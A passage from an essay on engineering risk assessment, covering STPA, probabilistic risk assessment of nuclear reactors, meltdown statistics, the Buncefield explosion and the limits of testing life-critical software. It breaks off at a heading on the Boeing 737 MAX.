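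Leveson has also compared STPA with official risk assessments of real military systems, including an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The helicopter's auxiliary power unit supplies electricity for de-icing the rotor blades if a main generator fails. The official assessment covered damage to this unit, but the STPA analysts found that the blades could ice up even when the unit was in perfect order, because the crew might not switch its generator on. The official assessment also rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing duplicate hardware and careful programming. Using STPA, the analysts found ways this could happen that Leveson considers realistic and fairly likely.

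In another case, a navy relied on the official assessment, ignored the STPA results, and put a ship into service. Within two months the ship collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says only that the cause sounds like one of the scenarios STPA had identified, and she calls her evidence from these projects anecdotal. The evidence also doesn't show that every extra scenario was worth finding.

Part of STPA's advantage may come from not needing numbers. In the early 1990s Leveson worked on the certification of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The team used a fault tree, but included human and software behaviour and events they couldn't quantify. She calls it the most complete fault tree she had seen in 35 years, though she believes STPA would have found more.

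### Normal accidents and worst cases

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any method could find all the dangerous combinations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that two properties, complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to accidents that nobody listed. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads quickly to the next, leaving operators little time or slack to intervene. If a system has both, a few small faults will eventually combine into an accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

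Perrow's evidence came from histories of accidents at chemical plants, on ships and aircraft and, above all, at Three Mile Island. Some involved safety equipment. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers had added metal plates at a late stage to make a meltdown less dangerous. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow concluded that adding safety devices can create new accidents by making a system more complex, and that society should abandon nuclear power.

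Accident histories can show how faults combine, but not how often complex, tightly coupled systems run safely. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both properties to some degree, and found that well-trained organisations operated them with very few accidents. Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure well enough to predict which systems will fail. Perrow's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that any list of scenarios, including one from STPA, is complete, but a designer can't use it to decide which scenario to add.

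Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, makes a broader argument about how people should reason. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he rejects the view that paying attention to unlikely disasters is irrational, and wants people to give more weight to consequences. In *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008), he argues that large disasters don't form a meaningful distribution resembling a normal curve, so rational thought about them can't rely on probability alone. His evidence is mainly that people and organisations already reason this way. The paper presents his approach as a complement to probability and proposes tools to keep it disciplined.

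The point about the normal curve is weaker than it may seem, because statisticians have other distributions for rare, extreme events. Organisations do plan for worst cases, but that doesn't show they plan wisely.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, makes the opposing case in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). He argues that worst-case thinking ignores the downsides of avoiding the worst case and can support either side of a decision. For example, a new nuclear plant might melt down, but without it, power shortages might bring society to collapse. Rejecting every option that could end in an imaginable disaster would therefore rule out both building the plant and not building it.

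STPA is less open to this objection than Clarke's argument because its hazards must be states that the designers can control and never want. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, even though every crash from the air begins with it. But the objection still applies when a precaution against one hazard makes another worse. If the designers of the Moscow aircraft had let the reversers deploy with less weight on the wheels, that accident would have been less likely, but a deployment in the air would have been more likely. Designers using STPA would identify both hazards and may find a better signal that reduces both. If they don't, someone has to choose a weight threshold, which is hard to do sensibly without some idea of how often each problem would arise.

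### Dividing the effort

Leveson and Thomas first suggest prioritizing scenarios by ranking the losses. Every scenario in STPA can be traced to at least one loss, so it can be ranked by how serious that loss is. This puts a fatal crash above a delayed flight, but it does little to separate the many scenarios in a safety analysis that lead to deaths.

Leveson next proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls, so that a hazard the design prevents ranks below one that depends on a pilot noticing a warning light. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* defines risk this way. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, puts the idea into a risk matrix, using the effectiveness of the safeguards as a "proxy for probability". One advantage is that an engineer can examine safeguards before any accident has happened.

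Ranking scenarios by severity and strength of controls can give the wrong priorities. An airliner has no defence against a meteor, so this ranking would put a meteor strike above a misleading wheel-speed reading. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson suggests judging plausibility instead of likelihood, which would presumably exclude the meteor strike. But calling a scenario implausible is itself a rough judgment of likelihood, much like calling an accident "not credible". Still, seeing that meteors can be ignored is easier than showing that a software error will occur less than once in a billion hours. Leveson's case is much stronger for scenarios of unknown likelihood than for those known to be extremely rare.

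She also answers that designers have less need to rank scenarios if the analysis starts early enough. One requirement about detecting touchdown can deal with a dozen scenarios, and adding it costs little before anyone has written the software. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70% to 90% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. Their approach helps much less with a finished system, where each change is expensive and may introduce new faults.

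### When the analysis stops

STPA gives the analyst a finite set of questions to start with. It lists four ways a command can be unsafe, so a control diagram with ten controllers, each with five commands, produces 200 cases to consider. Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete. They advise starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

But filling every box doesn't complete the analysis, because a command may be unsafe in many different circumstances, each with many causes. Leveson and Thomas's list of reasons for a missing touchdown signal ends with "etc." Their method continues until designers have "adequately" analysed and handled the hazards, and Leveson concedes that no process of this kind can guarantee completeness. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly so that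 reviewers can look for gaps.

Some gaps come from the control diagram itself, which shows commands and information but usually not where equipment stands or how a fire could spread. A diagram of Fukushima Daiichi could have shown several separate generators without showing that one flood could reach nearly all of their switchboards. An analyst who asks what could disable each generator may still think of the flood, but nothing in the diagram particularly points to it.

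Leveson and Thomas therefore want the work to continue after the system enters service. Designers should write down the assumptions that safety depends on, how and when to check each one, and what to do if it proves false. To keep the list manageable, designers can put off some checks until a particular change occurs, such as heavier air traffic.

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany, although both carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Safety had depended on having two air traffic controllers on duty, on pilots following TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and on airlines training them to do so. For some time, the control centre had left one controller to work alone at night, and one of the airlines had not given its pilots that training. Someone could have discovered both problems beforehand without estimating how likely a collision was.

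## Whether rare accident frequencies are known well enough to exclude scenarios

Leveson would rather do without likelihood estimates, but her objection is much weaker if the estimates are good. A regulator who excludes accidents rarer than once in a million years has to trust that analysts can distinguish them from accidents expected once every 10,000 years. To test this ability, reviewers have checked the analysts' calculations, and statisticians have compared the results with actual accidents.

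### The Lewis review

The best-known audit examined the Reactor Safety Study, Rasmussen's 1975 estimate of the risk from American reactors. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary, the agency appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included past critics and defenders of the study.

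Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method of the study they reviewed but could not tell whether its estimated frequency of core melts, once in 20,000 reactor-years, was too high or too low. The estimate could be too high because the study gave operators no credit for improvising and often adopted regulators' pessimistic assumptions. It could also be too low, because the study treated common-cause failures badly and might have missed some accidents. The reviewers were sure only that the study had understated its uncertainty, which it put at a factor of five.

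One of their examples concerns three neighbouring control rods, which must slide into the core to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, they fail together once in a million. Rasmussen's team didn't know which was nearer the truth, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gives once in a billion. An ordinary average gives about once in two million, which is 500 times as often. Nothing about control rods is a reason to prefer one kind of average over the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

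The reviewers also objected that the study extended its results from two plants to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump trip that cut one kind of meltdown risk tenfold in one of the two plants studied. They were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study concluded.

They also disagreed about how much risk the missing accidents could add. Some argued that several hundred reactor-years of operation would probably have produced warnings of any important accident the study had overlooked. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on the panel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a meltdown rate well below the limit set by experience.

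The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the findings on 18 January, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use it to compare accident sequences or alternative designs if they took account of the criticisms. They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision, or estimate a subsystem's failure rate without adequate data.

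Some in the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's numbers were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so it agreed with Lewis that the study had understated the uncertainty.

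### Counting meltdowns

Only operating experience could show who was nearer the truth. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011. They found four accidents: Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They left out military and experimental reactors, including the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The world's power reactors had by then run for 14,766 reactor-years, so the rate was

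4 ÷ 14,766 ≈ 1/3,700 per reactor-year.

The count could easily have been two or seven by chance. Rose and Sweeting therefore used the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when independent events occur at a steady average rate. If the average for that much operation were 1.09 accidents, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing four or more, and if it were 10.24, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing four or fewer. These limits give a 95% range from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

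World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from an industry body, puts the total at more than 20,000 reactor-years, and no other power reactor has melted down since Fukushima. The same method then gives these rates, with Fukushima counted as one accident or as three melted cores:

| Count | Reactor-years | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 accidents, to the end of 2011 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 13,500 |
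| 6 cores, to the end of 2011 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 6,700 |
| 4 accidents, latest total | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 18,000 |
| 6 cores, latest total | 20,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 9,100 |

Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The Poisson formula assumes independent events, so treating the meltdowns as separate accidents makes the range too narrow. But the NRC's benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years applies to each reactor, which is a reason to count all three. The world's record is compatible with that benchmark only if Fukushima counts as one accident. Counting it as three puts the benchmark just outside the latest range.

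Rasmussen's estimate of once in 20,000 reactor-years lies just outside the latest range if Fukushima counts as one accident, and well outside it if Fukushima counts as three. If it had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of four or more accidents by now would have been about 2%. But he made it for American light-water reactors, and the United States had one power-reactor meltdown in 3,731 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. His rate gives a 17% chance of at least one in that time, so the American record doesn't show that he was wrong. That record is stronger evidence against the industry's reply, because if the factor of 12 applied to core melts, the true rate would be once in 240,000 reactor-years and the chance of any American meltdown would have been about 1.5%.

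Rose and Sweeting list American and German studies whose average estimates range from once in 250,000 reactor-years to once in about 2,900. The 2,900 figure implies a higher accident rate than the world has recorded, so critics who say that PRA always understates the risk go too far.

The claims for newer designs are harder to test. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, quotes makers' estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for the French EPR and about one in two million for the American AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear power company have put the figure at one in ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. If a design runs for *N* reactor-years without an accident, an observer can be 95% confident only that its accident rate is below about 3/*N*. Confirming the EPR's figure this way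 would take 4.8 million accident-free reactor-years, or about 11,000 years if all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were EPRs.

The operating record can refute such a figure much sooner than it can confirm one. Suppose an engineer is 99.9% sure the world's reactors melt down once in a million reactor-years, and assigns the remaining 0.1% probability to a rate of once in 5,000. At the first rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce 0.02 meltdowns on average, but there were four. By Bayes' theorem, the engineer should now favour the higher rate by about 30,000 to one. Makers of new reactors can reply that they never claimed so low a rate for older ones.

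### Old designs and later fixes

Neither the Dumfries reactor nor Chernobyl was a light-water reactor, the type that most countries now build. If an analyst leaves out both accidents but keeps all 20,000 reactor-years, which understates the rate, the result is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. With only two accidents left, the range widens to between once in 2,800 and once in 83,000, and Rasmussen's figure falls well within it.

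Accidents also change the reactors that remain. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) gives several examples. After an early experimental reactor in Idaho lost control of its chain reaction, designers had to ensure that a rise in power would tend to reverse itself. The Three Mile Island accident led to full-scale control-room simulators and risk models of individual plants. Some experts conclude that the accident rate can't be known, because each accident changes the reactors in which the next one could happen.

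Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem, since their clients also learn from losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns if they test for changes over time. They collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for every death. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl. It has shown no statistically significant decline since then, and they estimate it at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year.

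Rose and Sweeting also looked at whether the accident rate fell with experience, and the answer depended on which list of accidents they used. *The Guardian*'s list showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Sovacool's longer list showed the rate falling from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. The IAEA makes its reports public for only 12 months, so researchers depend on accidents that became public in other ways. On Sovacool's list, American reactors had 13 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years and the rest of the world had fewer than four. Rose and Sweeting couldn't tell whether American reactors were less safe or their accidents were better reported.

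The defenders are therefore right that the pooled rate is out of date, but the measured improvement is modest. Sovacool's figures fell by a factor of 2.5, while the EPR's claimed rate is 320 times lower than once in 5,000. Designers may have used better equipment to achieve a reduction that operators of older plants could not have achieved by learning, but the only evidence for it is still the calculation that produced the claimed rate.

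Accident costs are more direct evidence against cutoffs. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but very expensive accidents became more prominent. In the pattern Wheatley and colleagues found, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare, whereas Farmer's line would require a release ten times as large to be 32 times as rare. The comparison is loose because dollars and curies of iodine measure different things. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) also found that safety analyses greatly underestimate the losses from nuclear accidents. If most of the harm comes from the few largest accidents, a cutoff that excludes the rarest accidents may exclude most of the risk.

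Because there have been so few large accidents, forecasts of the next one are also unreliable. Wheatley and colleagues first estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. After they expanded their list to 216 events, they changed the period for that 50% chance to 60 to 150 years. Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, reports that they still thought an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island was more likely than not every 10 to 20 years.

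### Buncefield

An analyst can also estimate an accident's frequency reasonably well but be wrong about its consequences. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch meant to stop the filling failed. A cloud of vapour spread beyond the depot and exploded. The blast injured 43 people and wrecked nearby offices, and the fire burned for days. Nobody died, largely because the offices were almost empty on a Sunday.

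Engineers can easily model a tank overflow with a fault tree, because the gauge and the switch both have to fail. But earlier safety assessors had treated a large pool fire as the worst credible accident at such a depot. Engineers generally expected petrol vapour in the open air to burn without a powerful blast. After the explosion, investigators concluded that trees and undergrowth along the edge of the site had probably made the flame accelerate. Even with a perfect estimate of how often tanks overflow, the assessors would have prepared for a pool fire rather than an explosion.

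They could have learned of the danger from old accident reports, because an overfilled petrol tank at Newark, New Jersey, had caused a large vapour explosion in 1983. Searching those reports would have been more useful than estimating the switch's failure rate more precisely.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Buncefield is an example of a general problem with very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the chance that matters is

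P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term, which covers the case where the argument is flawed. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to one that the argument had been flawed.

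Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to estimate roughly how often arguments fail. Journals retracted about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model puts the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Biomedical papers are a poor guide to reactor studies. The Lewis review is better evidence, since seven experts spent a year examining the most ambitious risk study of its time and found serious faults in it. A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw therefore looks optimistic for a PRA.

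An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. The Buncefield assessors' mistake and the Reactor Safety Study's mistake about control rods were both mainly in the model, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have found either.

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. The case for ignoring the calculated figure therefore depends on another figure that often has even less evidence behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody should be that confident in an argument, but there is no record of past disasters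 from which to estimate the risk if the argument failed.

With reactors there is a record to fall back on. Suppose that a buyer sees a 10% chance that the EPR's risk assessment is badly wrong, and assumes that in that case the reactor would do no better than the world's reactors have done so far. The estimated meltdown rate is then

(0.9 × 1/1,600,000) + (0.1 × 1/5,000) ≈ 1/49,000 per reactor-year.

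That is about 33 times the maker's figure. It would still be only about a fifth of the NRC's core damage benchmark, so doubting the calculation doesn't mean the reactor is unsafe. But the buyer could not use the original figure to exclude every accident rarer than once in a million years.

Ord and colleagues answer two objections. One is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. This is fair for the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of once in 20,000, where Lewis found errors in both directions, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The other objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no evidence could ever be enough. They reply that a second, independent argument helps. If each of two arguments has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million, and the total risk in the example falls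 to about two in a billion. This calculation assumes independence, but two teams that start from the same list of initiating events may both miss the same accident.

### Ranking weaknesses and counting near misses

Defenders of PRA can accept most of this because they value its ranking of weaknesses more than its estimate of total risk. Lewis and colleagues reported that a check-valve problem was the study's largest contributor to meltdown risk in pressurized-water reactors, and that the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. They also complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. Six months later, a small leak and human error combined in the accident at Three Mile Island.

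They also wanted analysts to study precursors, which are events that get part of the way to a serious accident. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment, but operators improvised and the core survived. The NRC later set up a precursor programme. For each event, analysts identify which safeguards were still working and calculate the chance that those would also have failed.

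Precursors supply evidence much sooner than meltdowns do. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 reactor-years and the remaining safeguards fail in one of every 100 such faults. A country with 100 reactors would see about one such fault a year, but only one meltdown a century. If the fault began occurring three times a year, engineers would notice long before a core melted.

Lewis and colleagues describe a real case. During a test at a German reactor, the system that inserts the control rods turned out not to work. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. Assuming monthly tests, an undetected failure would last two weeks on average, so the chance of finding the system out of action when the reactor needed it was about

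1/659 per year × 2/52 of a year ≈ 1/17,000.

This was four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. An estimate based on one failure is very uncertain, but this one came from an actual event and did not require a choice between two kinds of average.

Precursor studies still depend partly on PRA. Engineers can observe that a pump didn't start, but they usually need a model to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too and the core would have melted. A model that leaves out a shared cause of failure will make a near miss look safer than it was.

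A ranking also covers only the accidents in the model. According to Wheatley and colleagues, PRA specialists explain much of the gap between predictions and the record by saying that most assessments cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not justify quoting such a result as the plant's total risk. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, which combines a large database of precursors with general plant models, attributes 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant. If that is even roughly right, an owner who ranks only internal faults may fix them in the right order and still leave most of the risk, including flooding, unaddressed.

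### Which cutoffs survive

The evidence supports frequency cutoffs for events that happen often enough for analysts to count them. An initiating event that occurs once in 100 reactor-years would have happened about 37 times in the American record up to 2011, so analysts could estimate its rate to within about 40%. One that occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years would probably not have happened at all. Analysts can therefore use operating experience to check NEI 18-04's boundary between expected events and design-basis events, but it helps much less with the next boundary, at once in 10,000 plant-years, and almost not at all with the last, at once in two million.

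A cutoff at once in 10,000 can still be useful if an accident below it gets lighter treatment rather than none. If the estimate is wrong, the plant still has portable pumps or a realistic analysis to rely on. Under the same assumptions as before, allowing for a flawed argument raises an estimated risk of one in 10,000 by only about 1%.

Regulators can also keep using cutoffs to find problems. If a PRA estimates an accident's frequency to be above the limit, the owner has a specific sequence to examine and perhaps a valve that is cheap to fix. A result below the limit deserves less trust, because it may be low only because the analyst left out a branch. Comparing two designs with the same model is more reliable than comparing either with a fixed number, as long as the model covers their differences.

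Dropping a scenario entirely because its calculated frequency is below once in a million years is the least supported use of these calculations. To exclude it, an engineer needs a reason that would still hold if the calculation were wrong. For example, the plant might contain too little radioactive material to do the harm, or the accident might require several barriers to fail, where tests have shown how often each one fails and an inspection has looked for anything they share. The calculated frequency can then serve as a check on that reason, and if the two disagree, the engineer should keep the scenario until someone finds out why.

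## Design faults and deliberate attacks, which have no ordinary failure rate

Engineers can count how often pumps and valves wear out, but those records are almost no help with two other causes of accidents. One is a mistake in the design, which is there from the first day but does no harm until particular circumstances arise. The other is a person who wants to cause harm and picks a moment when an attack is likely to work. Engineers have therefore had to find other ways to decide which of these scenarios a design must withstand.

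Much of the research on design faults concerns software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli point out that a program either meets its specification or doesn't. A faulty program appears to fail at random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If a program mishandles one combination of speed and altitude, it will fail whenever an aircraft meets that combination, so its failure rate may vary greatly between airlines that fly different routes.

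*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes another difference that undermines the use of bounding scenarios. If a bridge holds more weight than it will ever carry in use, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold lighter loads. Software usually doesn't allow this inference, because a tiny change in an input can change the output completely. A flight-control program that copes with a violent storm may still fail in calm air when two sensor readings arrive in an unusual order. Building the same functions without software doesn't solve the problem if the result is just as complex.

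### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose that a program fails on a fraction *p* of its trials. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

When *np* is 3, this chance is about 5%. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The same formula applies to hours of running, as it did to reactor-years without an accident. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, aviation's limit for each catastrophic failure condition, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

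Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see even one failure. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Running several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
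| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Speeding up the test helps with slow systems. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test ten a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so its test can't be sped up much.

Computers have become much cheaper since then. In a later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that testers can now simulate far more hours of operation. The main doubts then concern the test itself, such as whether testers can trust the software that marks each answer right or wrong.

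Cars have the same problem, even though their reliability standards are lower. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that developers would have to drive self-driving cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how often the cars cause injuries and deaths. This would take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that this treats test driving as the only evidence. It argues that developers also take many precautions, so a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

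Littlewood and Strigini had examined that question in 1993 using Bayes' theorem. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably last a million only if they more or less believed that before the test.

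The prior belief therefore needs its own evidence, and a good record for the development method provides only limited evidence. If a company has succeeded all ten times it used a method, and there is no other evidence, the same kind of calculation gives the next attempt an 11 in 12 chance of success. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high for a flight-control program. The calculation also assumes that the next program is similar to the previous ten, and engineers have no agreed way to measure that similarity.

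Programmers improve a program by fixing the faults they find in testing, but testing finds the faults that show up often and leaves the rare ones. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for a flight-control system, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost certainly miss any particular fault of this kind, but if 5,000 customers ran the program continuously, one of them would encounter it about once a year.

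### Rigour in place of a number

Testing can't supply a failure rate for design faults, so aviation regulators look at how carefully the manufacturer worked. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2024, notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states it could be in. Manufacturers may use *development assurance*, a planned programme of work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse effects.

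The industry's software standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition down to E for software with no effect on safety. The levels differ in, among other things, how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Suppose that a program applies an aircraft's brakes if there is weight on the wheels and the wheels are turning:

- At level C, used for major conditions, the tests have to run every instruction. One test with both statements true would run the braking instruction.
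- At level B, used for hazardous conditions, every decision also has to come out both ways, so the programmers add a test in which the brakes stay off.
- At level A, they have to show that each part of the decision can change the result by itself. This takes three tests, one with both statements true, one with no weight on the wheels, and one with the wheels not turning.

None of these tests would reveal the wet-runway problem that STPA identifies, because the program would be following its specification.

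The standard sets no failure rate for software. Its writers considered setting one, but decided that methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level they needed. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this position in 1993, arguing that regulators wanted a very low failure probability and, because nobody could prove it, accepted another method that was not sufficient. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini, others were citing their argument to defend the standard, on the grounds that demanding a proof nobody can give is pointless.

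Experience gives the standard some support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. The failures they know of came from the requirements. Airliners have flown far longer than any test programme could last, so this is good evidence that careful checking works for the kinds of program written so far, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for the next one. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that engineers rarely collect evidence on how well particular practices work. Users of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard with graded levels like aviation's, had not agreed on what reliability they could claim for a system built to a given level.

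They suggested that careful development is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a very low failure rate. A program that fails once in a billion hours has about a 64% chance of getting through a large fleet's 450 million flight hours without a failure. A program with a 64% chance of having no dangerous faults has at least as good a chance, even if any such fault is certain to make it fail. Testers can't demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate, but a reviewer may be able to use the programmers' methods to judge the chance that a program has no such faults. The two programs aren't equally safe, however, because the second, if faulty, could cause several crashes before anyone corrected it.

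### Diverse programs and backups

Since a second copy of a program repeats the first one's mistakes, some designers have different teams write separate versions from one specification. Three versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system will fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the failure rate is known only to lie between zero and about once in 100 hours.

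The best-known test of this assumption contradicted it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later experiments confirmed the result.

This can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Imagine that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version gets a tenth of these wrong, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. But on a hard input, each has one chance in ten of failing, so both fail on

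1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

of all inputs, 100 times as many.

Such overlaps are hard to rule out by testing. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen, yet the joint failure rate might be 1,000 times what they had calculated. Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diverse versions are somewhat more reliable than a single version. An engineer can therefore use them as a further layer of protection, but should not report the product of their failure rates as the joint rate.

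A simpler approach is to design the plant so that no program has to be that reliable. A British draft guide of 1991 told nuclear assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed greater reliability had to add a separate safety system. Requirements have still become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini noted that by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

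The NRC settled its policy on digital control systems in 1993, when manufacturers were proposing them for a new generation of reactors. The policy assumes that a software fault can disable every copy of a program, whatever the probability. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant assumes that such a fault disables the digital protection system at the same time. If the plant would then lose a safety function, it needs another way to perform that function or a substitute for it, and this backup must be unlikely to fail from the same fault as the protection system. The control room must also have separate displays and controls so that operators can start the main safety systems by hand.

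The NRC considered such faults beyond the design basis, so analysts could use realistic assumptions, and the backup didn't have to meet the strictest quality standards. The backup, like a portable pump, is useful whatever caused the failure.

Plant owners found the policy expensive, and some kept ageing analogue equipment rather than replace it. In 2023 the commissioners expanded the policy so that an applicant could use risk assessment to justify measures other than a diverse backup. Nobody can establish the software's failure rate, but an analyst can avoid estimating it by assuming that the software always fails. If the accident in which the software is needed happens only once in a million years, the harm can't occur more often than that. This works when the accident is rare. For common events, such as a loss of grid power, the applicant needs either the diverse backup or a failure probability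 it can defend.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

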